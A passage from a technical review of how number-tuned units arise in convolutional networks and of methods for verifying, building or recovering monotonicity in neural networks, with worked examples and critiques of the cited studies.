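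The connections are better evidence than a tuned curve alone, because different combinations of units can produce the same curve. As the first section showed, two rising units can also produce a peak, and ReLU(n − 1) − 2 ReLU(n − 4) matches the pre-activation in the first table at every n. Random sums of rising and falling responses are enough to produce tuning in the simulation, but only the network's weights can show that its tuned units are built this way. An even more direct test would be to silence the falling units and check whether the preferred numbers move upwards. In the second table, removing the falling response moves every peak to 7.

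Other mechanisms can produce number tuning without learning. Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense*, obtained number-selective units with random weights in a model where neurons in the same layer suppress one another. This makes it risky to assume that Kim and colleagues' explanation of AlexNet also applies to the brain's number neurons, though it does not count against that explanation for AlexNet.

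The idea that monotone responses come first, known as summation coding, is older than either study. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes a network that Stoianov and Zorzi trained to reconstruct images of up to 32 objects. Some of its hidden neurons responded monotonically to number. The review treats summation coding and number-selective neurons as compatible, and reports evidence that summation coding is the more general mechanism. *Spontaneous emergence of magnitude comparison units in untrained deep neural networks* (Choi, Lee and Paik, 2022) applied the same idea to units tuned to the proportion of white and black dots, or to the difference between them.

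### Counting units instead of choosing them

A test applied to every unit in a layer doesn't depend on which curves an analyst picks, unlike RGRGRG's study of four chosen neurons. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 43,264 units, so 7.7 per cent of them is about 3,300.

The 43,264 units are 256 filters, each applied at 169 positions, so they have only 256 different sets of incoming weights, and the 3,300 findings are not independent. Repeating the test with new random weights is more informative than counting more units in one network, and Cho and colleagues used 20 untrained networks.

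The number of rising and falling units also depends on how strictly one defines them. If a unit's average responses to the 16 numbers were in random order, the highest would still be at 1 or 30 one time in eight. Sorting units by preferred number alone can therefore count many irregular curves as monotone.

### Number or something that grows with it

An untrained network could easily produce responses that rise or fall with the number of dots without representing number. Standard preprocessing gives black pixels a value of about −2 and white pixels a value of about 2. If a filter's weights add up to −1, its pre-activation is about 2 on a black background and about −2 inside a large white dot. Adding white dots turns such units off in more places, so their average response falls. If the weights add up to 1, the average response rises. The sum of random weights is positive about half the time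 and negative about half the time, and both kinds of unit mostly measure white area.

The images with equal total area are meant to rule this out. However, they leave other differences, such as the total length of the dots' edges. If n equal dots share a total area A, their combined edge length is 2√(πAn), which grows with n. When the number of dots quadruples, the images change as follows:

| Images | Total area | Total edge length | Dot diameter |
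|---|---|---|---|
| dots of fixed size | × 4 | × 4 | unchanged |
| dots of equal total area | unchanged | × 2 | halved |

The response of a unit that detects edges would therefore rise with the number of dots in both kinds of image. If edge length rises with number, any response that rises with edge length also rises with number, so the direction of the curve can't show which of the two the unit responds to. A peak in the curve can't show this either, since a unit tuned to a medium edge length would look tuned to a medium number.

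The statistical test should exclude a pure edge detector, because edge length grows fourfold in one set of images and only twofold in the other, which should produce an interaction between number and image set. But with only seven images per combination, the test may not detect that interaction.

### What happens with more images

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test on an object-recognition network with more images. The share of number-selective units fell from 9.6 per cent to about 2 per cent with 20 images per combination, and to zero with 80. They also found that 12.8 per cent of units in a network with random weights passed the original test. They considered this absurd and took it as proof that the test was faulty. Soon afterwards, Kim and colleagues presented selective units in untrained networks as a discovery.

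Zhang and Wu conclude that the selective units were a product of the small sample, but I think their numbers support a different conclusion. If the test's assumptions hold, a unit that ignored number, dot size and layout would pass about 1 per cent of the time, however many images were used. Such false positives would account for about 376 units, not 3,601, and the share would stay near 1 per cent instead of dropping to zero.

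The likelier explanation is that the test requires two results to be non-significant, which becomes harder with more data. Going from seven images to 80 shrinks the standard errors by a factor of 3.4, so an easily missed difference of 1.5 standard errors between image sets becomes a clear difference of five. The units therefore probably did respond to the number of dots or something closely related to it, but also slightly to size or layout. This is a weaker claim than calling them number detectors, but the rising and falling responses of such units are still enough to construct peaks.

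When Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of dots, 68.4 per cent of its units were number-selective, and about 60 per cent still were under the stricter test with 100 images per combination. The network's accuracy was 95.6 per cent on new images of the same kind, but only 64.2 per cent when the dots varied 50 per cent more in size. It remained high for up to four dots and declined for larger numbers.

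*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) reports falling units in a network trained on objects. These units responded most to an image with no items and progressively less as items were added. Removing them impaired the network's judgement of zero in particular. The experiment can't show whether the units respond to number, because an empty image also has no edges and no area covered by dots.

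### When two quantities conflict

Separating the effect of number from that of other quantities requires images in which they would lead to different answers. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (2020), Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues gave networks and people the same comparison task, with images designed to measure the influence of features such as density and area. The networks reproduced the human pattern of judgements. The researchers argue that this reconciles the view that people have a specialised system for number with the view that people estimate number from those other features.

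Cho and colleagues tested how well a classifier reading AlexNet's last convolutional layer could compare number and proportion. It picked the image with more dots 84.5 per cent of the time when AlexNet was untrained and 85.4 per cent when it was trained. They then used black and white dots and asked which image had the larger proportion of white ones. When the image with the larger proportion had fewer white dots (three out of four against five out of ten, for example), accuracy was 49.9 per cent for the untrained network, which is chance, and 60.6 per cent for the trained one. The trained network scored 78.9 per cent when the image with the larger proportion also had more white dots, so the count still influenced its answers.

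An untrained network can therefore support accurate number comparisons without separating number from other quantities. High accuracy on pairs where the two quantities conflict can also be misleading. A network trained on images of random noise scored 72.5 per cent on these pairs but only 52.3 per cent on pairs where the quantities agreed, so it had not learned to judge proportion well.

Cho and colleagues looked for the cause in the whole population of units. They identified the directions along which a layer's activity changes with number and those along which it changes with proportion. Training on natural images increased the angle between these two sets of directions in all 12 models they examined. This happened with or without category labels, but training AlexNet with shuffled labels reduced the angle below its untrained value. When they artificially widened the angle in trained networks,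 removing information about one quantity did less damage to the reading of the other.

Their analysis has a further consequence, which they do not draw, for the rising and falling units. In AlexNet, a single direction captured most of the variation with number. If that were the whole story, the average response of every unit i would have the form

rᵢ(n) = mᵢ + aᵢ s(n),

where s is one curve shared by all the units, and mᵢ and aᵢ are two numbers that belong to the unit. If s rises, units with a positive aᵢ rise, units with a negative aᵢ fall, and no unit peaks in the middle. Units tuned to middle numbers must then owe their peaks to the small remainder. They can still be numerous, because the number-selectivity test counts units and ignores the size of their responses. But most of the layer's response to number would come from rising and falling units, as summation coding suggests.

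None of this establishes where animals' number sense comes from. In their commentary *The number sense*, Yang and Collignon (2025) call this sense "likely innate, surely not visual". If they are right, networks that receive only images can at most model how an existing number sense processes visual input.

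## Monotonicity proved, built in or recovered by splitting a network

A plot of average response against number of dots covers only the images that the researchers made, so it can't rule out a fall on other images. To be sure that a pre-activation never falls, an analyst needs an argument that covers every input in the range. The analyst can try to prove this from a trained network's weights, or build a network in which the pre-activation cannot fall. A third approach, the most general, rewrites any ReLU network as the difference of two rising functions, but it doesn't show whether any neuron's pre-activation rises or falls.

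### Exact contributions inside one linear region

Within a single linear region, the direction needs no proof beyond arithmetic. Take z = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) at x = 2 and y = 0.5. Both hidden neurons are on, so

z = x − 2(x + y − 1) = −x − 2y + 2.

At this point x contributes −2, y contributes −1 and the constant contributes 2, which add up to the neuron's exact pre-activation, −1. The closed-form coefficients of Sudjianto and colleagues give the same kind of breakdown for deeper networks.

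The breakdown holds until a hidden neuron switches. A hidden neuron with pre-activation p and slope s in x switches when x has changed by −p/s. Here the second hidden neuron has p = 1.5 and s = 1, so it switches off when x drops from 2 to 0.5. Below that, z rises with x instead of falling. At x = 0.2 the formula gives 0.8, but the true value is 0.2. A list of contributions at one input is therefore exact at that input but can be wrong a short distance away.

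The sizes of the contributions also depend on where we set the zero of x. If we measure x from 2 instead of 0, its contribution at this point becomes 0 and the constant changes to make up the difference. The slope in x remains −1, so a proof about direction should be about slopes.

### Finding the lowest slope in any region

Most networks have too many regions to check one by one, so Liu and colleagues search for the lowest slope anywhere in the input range. They certify the output of a network with one hidden layer,

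f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

f is also the pre-activation of a second-layer neuron, apart from a bias, so the method also applies to neurons inside a network. The slope of f in one input is the sum of aᵢwᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is now the weight from that input and sᵢ is 1 if hidden neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. If the smallest possible sum is zero or more, f never falls as that input increases.

The search must exclude on/off patterns that no input produces. Let p be a hidden neuron's pre-activation, and let l and u be lower and upper bounds on p over the whole input range, with l negative and u positive. Two inequalities connect s to the input:

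p ≤ u × s and p ≥ l × (1 − s).

A positive p forces s to be 1, and a negative p forces it to be 0. The problem is linear except that s must be a whole number, so it is a mixed-integer linear programme. Commercial solvers exist for this standard kind of optimisation problem.

For example, let z = ReLU(x) − ½ ReLU(x − 1), with x between −1 and 3. The slope is s₁ − ½s₂. Different methods give different lower bounds on it:

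| Method | Lower bound on the slope |
|---|---|
| let s₁ and s₂ take any values, whatever x is | −½ |
| keep the inequalities but allow fractions between 0 and 1 | −¼ |
| require whole numbers | 0 |

The first bound comes from a pattern in which only the second neuron is on. This pattern cannot occur, because x − 1 is never positive when x is negative. The second method, linear relaxation, is fast, but at x = 0 it allows s₁ = 0 and s₂ = ½.

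A solver can close the gap by trying both values of s₂. With s₂ = 0, the slope can't be negative. With s₂ = 1, x must be at least 1, which forces s₁ to be 1 and gives a slope of ½. The minimum slope is therefore 0, so z never decreases. A solver can stop before finding the exact minimum, because any lower bound of zero or more completes the proof.

A negative minimum can be a false alarm, so it needs a further check. Suppose z = ReLU(x) − ½ ReLU(x + y − 1), with y between 0 and 1. This z never falls as x increases. But at x = 0 and y = 1 both hidden pre-activations are exactly zero, so the inequalities allow each s to be 0 or 1, and the programme can choose s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1 and return −½. If y can go up to 2, the violation is real. At y = 2, z falls from 0 to −½ as x goes from −1 to 0. Comparing z at two nearby inputs shows whether it actually falls.

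The same approach works for GELU and SiLU. Liu and colleagues divide the range of a hidden pre-activation into intervals and bound the activation function's slope in each. More intervals tighten the bounds but add integer variables.

### The cost of a proof

Liu and colleagues' verification took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer when the first layer had 100 neurons. They considered an exact solution impractical for about 1,000 integer variables. These figures date from 2020, and solvers and hardware have changed since.

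Depth is the harder problem because the slope of a deep network contains products of on/off variables from different layers. Liu and colleagues introduce a new variable for every such product. A network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each would need 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 new variables, and Liu and colleagues expected solvers to fail to solve the problem within a time limit such as an hour.

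Calculating the slope layer by layer would reduce that number, because four linear inequalities are enough to express the product of an on/off variable and a bounded number. The same network would then need only 60 whole-number variables, one per neuron, although loose bounds could still make the search slow.

Liu and colleagues instead split a deep network into two-layer blocks and check that each block is increasing. If every block is increasing, so is the whole network. But the network can also be increasing when some blocks are not, since two decreasing blocks in a row make an increasing function. They therefore train every block to be increasing. In an ordinary network, a block that failed the check would not prove that the whole network isn't increasing.

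Searching for violations that affect one particular person, like the one in the COMPAS data, takes less computation. This search compares outputs instead of slopes, so it needs only one on/off variable per neuron at any depth. If it finds no violation, that result applies only to that person.

### Training until the proof succeeds

An ordinary network will often fail the test, so Liu and colleagues train networks to pass it. They add a penalty for negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random inputs at each training step, and then run the test. If the network fails, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. The penalty alone doesn't guarantee monotonicity between the sampled points, but the test covers the whole range.

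They compared the resulting networks with other monotone models on four datasets:

| Task | Verified network | Best other method | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending, accuracy | 68.8% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| blog comments, error | 0.158 | 0.161 | 0.168 |
| loan default, accuracy | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| chest X-rays, accuracy | 66.3% | 65.4% | 64.7% |

The gains are small, and the one on loans is no larger than the variation between runs. On the X-rays, the advantage depended on retraining the part of the network that processes the image. With that part frozen, accuracy was 62.3 per cent, lower than for any other method in the comparison. The comparison includes no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

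### Networks that are monotone by construction

Monotonicity needs no verification when a network has non-negative weights and a rising activation function, because the product of the weights along every path is non-negative. But with ReLU, such networks can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input grows. They cannot represent even min(x, 1), which rises to 1 and then stays level. Designers have often instead used activation functions that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid, but these make training harder and limit how large the output can grow.

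In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) prove that a network with non-negative weights and enough neurons can match any increasing function at any finite set of points, even if each activation function levels off on only one side. Three hidden layers are enough if they alternate between ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, and its reflection −ReLU(−x), which is flat for positive inputs.

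The main building block is a step. For a large number c, the function

ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − cx))

is 0 until x reaches −0.5/c, climbs to 1 by x = 0.5/c and then stays there. Increasing c makes the climb as steep as one likes. Later layers combine steps in different directions into the required function.

The formula contains only ordinary ReLUs, with minus signs in front of x and the inner ReLU. This is why Sartor and colleagues can also use ReLU throughout if they make all the weights non-positive instead of non-negative. Their construction has four layers of weights, so each path multiplies four non-positive numbers and the product is never negative. For example, min(x, 1) rises but isn't convex, and it can be written with non-positive weights as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Changing the sign of every weight therefore extends the possible functions from convex rising ones to all rising ones, given enough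 neurons.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. Sartor and colleagues propose another design that chooses the activation according to each weight's sign, so that training can adjust the weights freely. They report that it compares well with earlier monotone networks.

They group Liu and colleagues' method with those that do not guarantee monotonicity. The training penalty alone gives no guarantee, but a network that has passed the verification is guaranteed to be monotonic. They also warn that such verification can take a prohibitive amount of computation, which was still a reason to prefer built-in monotonicity in 2025.

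### Monotone only above a chosen layer

Many tasks are not monotone in their inputs. For example, brightening a pixel can make an image look more or less like an 8, depending on where the pixel is. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) therefore leaves the early layers unconstrained and requires monotonicity only from a chosen hidden layer to the output. The early layers can learn any features, and the output then either always rises or always falls as a given feature increases, whatever the values of the others.

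MonoNet's upper layers use positive weights. To allow decreasing relationships too, it multiplies each feature i by a number αᵢ before these layers and each output j by a number βⱼ after them. The sign of αᵢβⱼ then determines whether output j increases or decreases with feature i.

The resulting directions are arbitrary only when there is one output, though Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe them as arbitrary for each feature and output. With two outputs, if the first feature raises both, β₁ and β₂ have the same sign, so the second feature must either raise both outputs or lower both.

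They argue that MonoNet loses no expressive power, because the last layer of an ordinary network is already monotone in each of its inputs. The argument is sound in principle, but it also shows that the constraint can be weak, since every ordinary network satisfies it when the chosen layer is the last hidden one. The practical benefit comes from choosing a very small layer, which had three neurons in their experiments. MonoNet was more accurate than both a decision tree and a points-based risk score on three of five datasets, and less accurate than the better of the two on the others.

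The features themselves still need explaining. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez sorted people in an income dataset by the value of one feature and compared those with the highest and lowest values. Never-married women were common at the top and married men at the bottom, and the predicted chance of a high income fell as the feature rose. This comparison describes the extremes, but not how the feature depends on each input. Since the inputs were yes-or-no answers, a plot against any one of them would have only two points and would always look monotone.

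Liu and colleagues tried a similar design on handwritten digits, training networks to tell two digits apart, such as 2 and 7. Three convolutional layers feed two neurons, A and B, and a further hidden layer turns their outputs into probabilities. The constraint makes the probability of the first digit rise with A and fall with B. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the second digit's probability does the opposite.

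To see what A had learned, Liu and colleagues removed the 5 per cent of pixels that affected it most. In the constrained network, this turned a 2 into something like a 7, with similar results for 8 and 3 and for 7 and 1. In an unconstrained network, it barely changed the digits' shapes. The constrained networks also made fewer mistakes than unconstrained ones on images altered to mislead them, and were about as accurate on unaltered images.

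The images are appealing, but there are only three examples, and readers judge them by eye. The comparison is also uneven, because nothing in the unconstrained network makes A represent the first digit. The design guarantees the sign of A's effect on the answer, but it does not constrain how A responds to individual pixels.

### Splitting a trained network

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, look for monotone parts in networks that nobody trained to be monotone. Any ReLU network f can be written as g − h, where g and h are both rising and convex. The key identity is

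ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

The split replaces each number in the network with a pair whose difference is that number. For an input x that pair can be x and 0. At each layer, let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the sizes of the negative ones, and let a⁺ and a⁻ be the pairs from the previous layer. The calculation is

1. z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻
2. z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻
3. new a⁺ = max(z⁺, z⁻), new a⁻ = z⁻

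A positive bias is added to z⁺, and the absolute value of a negative bias is added to z⁻. Each step uses only addition, multiplication by non-negative weights, and maxima, so no value in either part can decrease when a⁺ or a⁻ increases.

The first section's neuron has weights 2 and −3 and bias 1. For inputs 4 and 2, z⁺ = 8 + 1 = 9 and z⁻ = 6, so the new pair is 9 and 6, and their difference is the correct output, 3. If the second input rises to 4, z⁻ becomes 12, the new pair is 12 and 12, and the output is 0. The pre-activation can still be recovered as 9 − 12 = −3, although an ordinary ReLU would have discarded it.

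None of this makes the original neuron monotone. For z = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), the split gives

g = ReLU(x) + 2 and h = 2 max(x, 1).

The functions g and h both rise throughout. Their difference, f = g − h, rises from 0 to 1 and then falls once h starts to rise twice as fast as g. Even −x, which falls everywhere, is the difference of 0 and x, neither of which ever falls. The split is also not unique, since adding the same rising function to both parts leaves the difference unchanged. Finding the direction of f still requires comparing the slopes of g and h at every point, which is the original problem.

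The split also causes numerical trouble because positive and negative terms, which partly cancel at each layer of an ordinary network, accumulate instead. If the absolute weights into each neuron added up to 20, for example, 14 layers could multiply a number by about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. In the late layers of the image classifier VGG16, Zimmermann and Loho found activations of about 10¹⁸ and rounding errors of about 10⁹, even though they corrected the values at every layer.

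Adding the same number to both members of a pair doesn't change their difference, so shifting the pairs towards zero is one way to limit their growth. In the main experiments, Zimmermann and Loho multiply a layer's activations by 0.1 whenever any of them exceeds 10 in absolute value, then correct the pairs so that their differences match the original network's activations. The slopes grow in the same way, so the method subtracts α times the sum of the slopes in a⁺ and a⁻ from each. This leaves the slopes of the monotone parts unchanged when α = 0 and gives multiples of the original network's slopes when α = 0.5.

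Zimmermann and Loho also extend the theory to networks that multiply activations, as gated neurons and attention do. A product of two pairs splits into

(a⁺ − a⁻)(b⁺ − b⁻) = (a⁺b⁺ + a⁻b⁻) − (a⁺b⁻ + a⁻b⁺).

Each bracket on the right rises with all four numbers only if none of them is negative. They have not yet adapted their explanation methods to transformers.

### Heat maps from the split

So far, the split has mainly been used to make heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly determine a classifier's answer. Zimmermann and Loho's method, SplitCAM, multiplies a layer's activations by slopes from the split network. They chose layers and settings on 50 images and tested them on 566 others, each with a known outline of the object.

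The table shows some of the results for VGG16. The second column gives the share of images in which the map's highest point lies inside the object. The third shows how much the score of the chosen class falls as one removes the highest-ranked pixels, up to 20 per cent of the image. Higher values are better in both columns. Guided Backprop and LayerCAM are older methods.

| Heat map | Highest point in object | Fall in score |
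|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, layer 26 | 93.8% | 1.59 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 83.6% | 2.40 |
| Guided Backprop, layer 5 | 88.7% | 2.09 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 79.8% | 2.47 |
| random map | 45.8% | 1.59 |
| exact outline of the object | 100% | 1.05 |

The SplitCAM map that best points to the object is no better than a random map at finding pixels whose removal lowers the score. This may be partly due to a flaw in the measure, since the object's exact outline does even worse. On the newer classifier ResNet18, SplitCAM's highest point was inside the object 97.2 per cent of the time and LayerCAM's 97.1 per cent, so SplitCAM does not keep the advantage it had on VGG16.

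It is also doubtful that monotonicity explains the advantage. A simpler map made only from the slopes at layer 26 had its highest point in the object 89.8 per cent of the time at α = 0.5 and 95.6 per cent at α = 0.35. At α = 0, which uses the actual slopes of the monotone parts, the figure was 40.1 per cent, worse than a random map. The best results came from mixing these slopes with the original network's, which involves subtraction, so the slopes can be negative again. The 93.8 per cent result also used a rule for combining neighbouring positions that, as Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge, breaks monotonicity.

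In a further test, Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of VGG16's last three layers with random numbers. A map that explains the network's answer should then change a great deal. The maps from SplitLRP, a related method that passes the output score backwards through the split network, hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.999 between old and new maps. They attribute this serious failure to the same growth of the weights through the layers.

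For SplitCAM, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.73. The paper calls this substantially lower than the correlations for all the older methods, but several of those were about 0.1, so the claim holds for only one of the three similarity measures.

### When every class score rises

Zimmermann and Loho also trained networks with non-negative weights from scratch to recognise handwritten digits. In these networks, brightening any pixel can never lower the score of any digit. A fully connected version reached 98.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.39 per cent without the constraint. A convolutional version reached 98.50 per cent, compared with 99.19 per cent.

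The split explains how this is possible. The score of each class c can be written as g_c − h_c. Adding the sum of all the h functions to every score changes the score of class c to g_c plus the h functions of the other classes, which is rising and convex. Every score gains the same amount, so the highest score still belongs to the same class. For example, if two classes have scores −x and x − 1, adding x gives 0 and 2x − 1. The second class still wins when x is above 0.5, but neither score now falls as x increases.

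A proof that a class score rises with an input therefore doesn't show that the class becomes more likely. To show that, an analyst has to certify the difference between two scores. Liu and colleagues' method can do this because the difference is another weighted sum of the same hidden neurons.

Zimmermann and Loho also trained pairs of networks whose scores are g(x) − h(1 − x), so that h receives the image with black and white reversed. If g and h both rise with their inputs, the score rises with every pixel, because subtracting h cancels the effect of reversing its input. In their clearest example, an image of a 3, the slopes of g followed the strokes that were present, and the slopes of h marked the gaps that extra strokes would fill to make a 6, 8 or 9.

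That example came from a version whose first layer may have negative weights, so g and h were convex but not necessarily monotone in the pixels. Zimmermann and Loho could not establish the same separation between present and missing features in the split versions of VGG16 and ResNet18.
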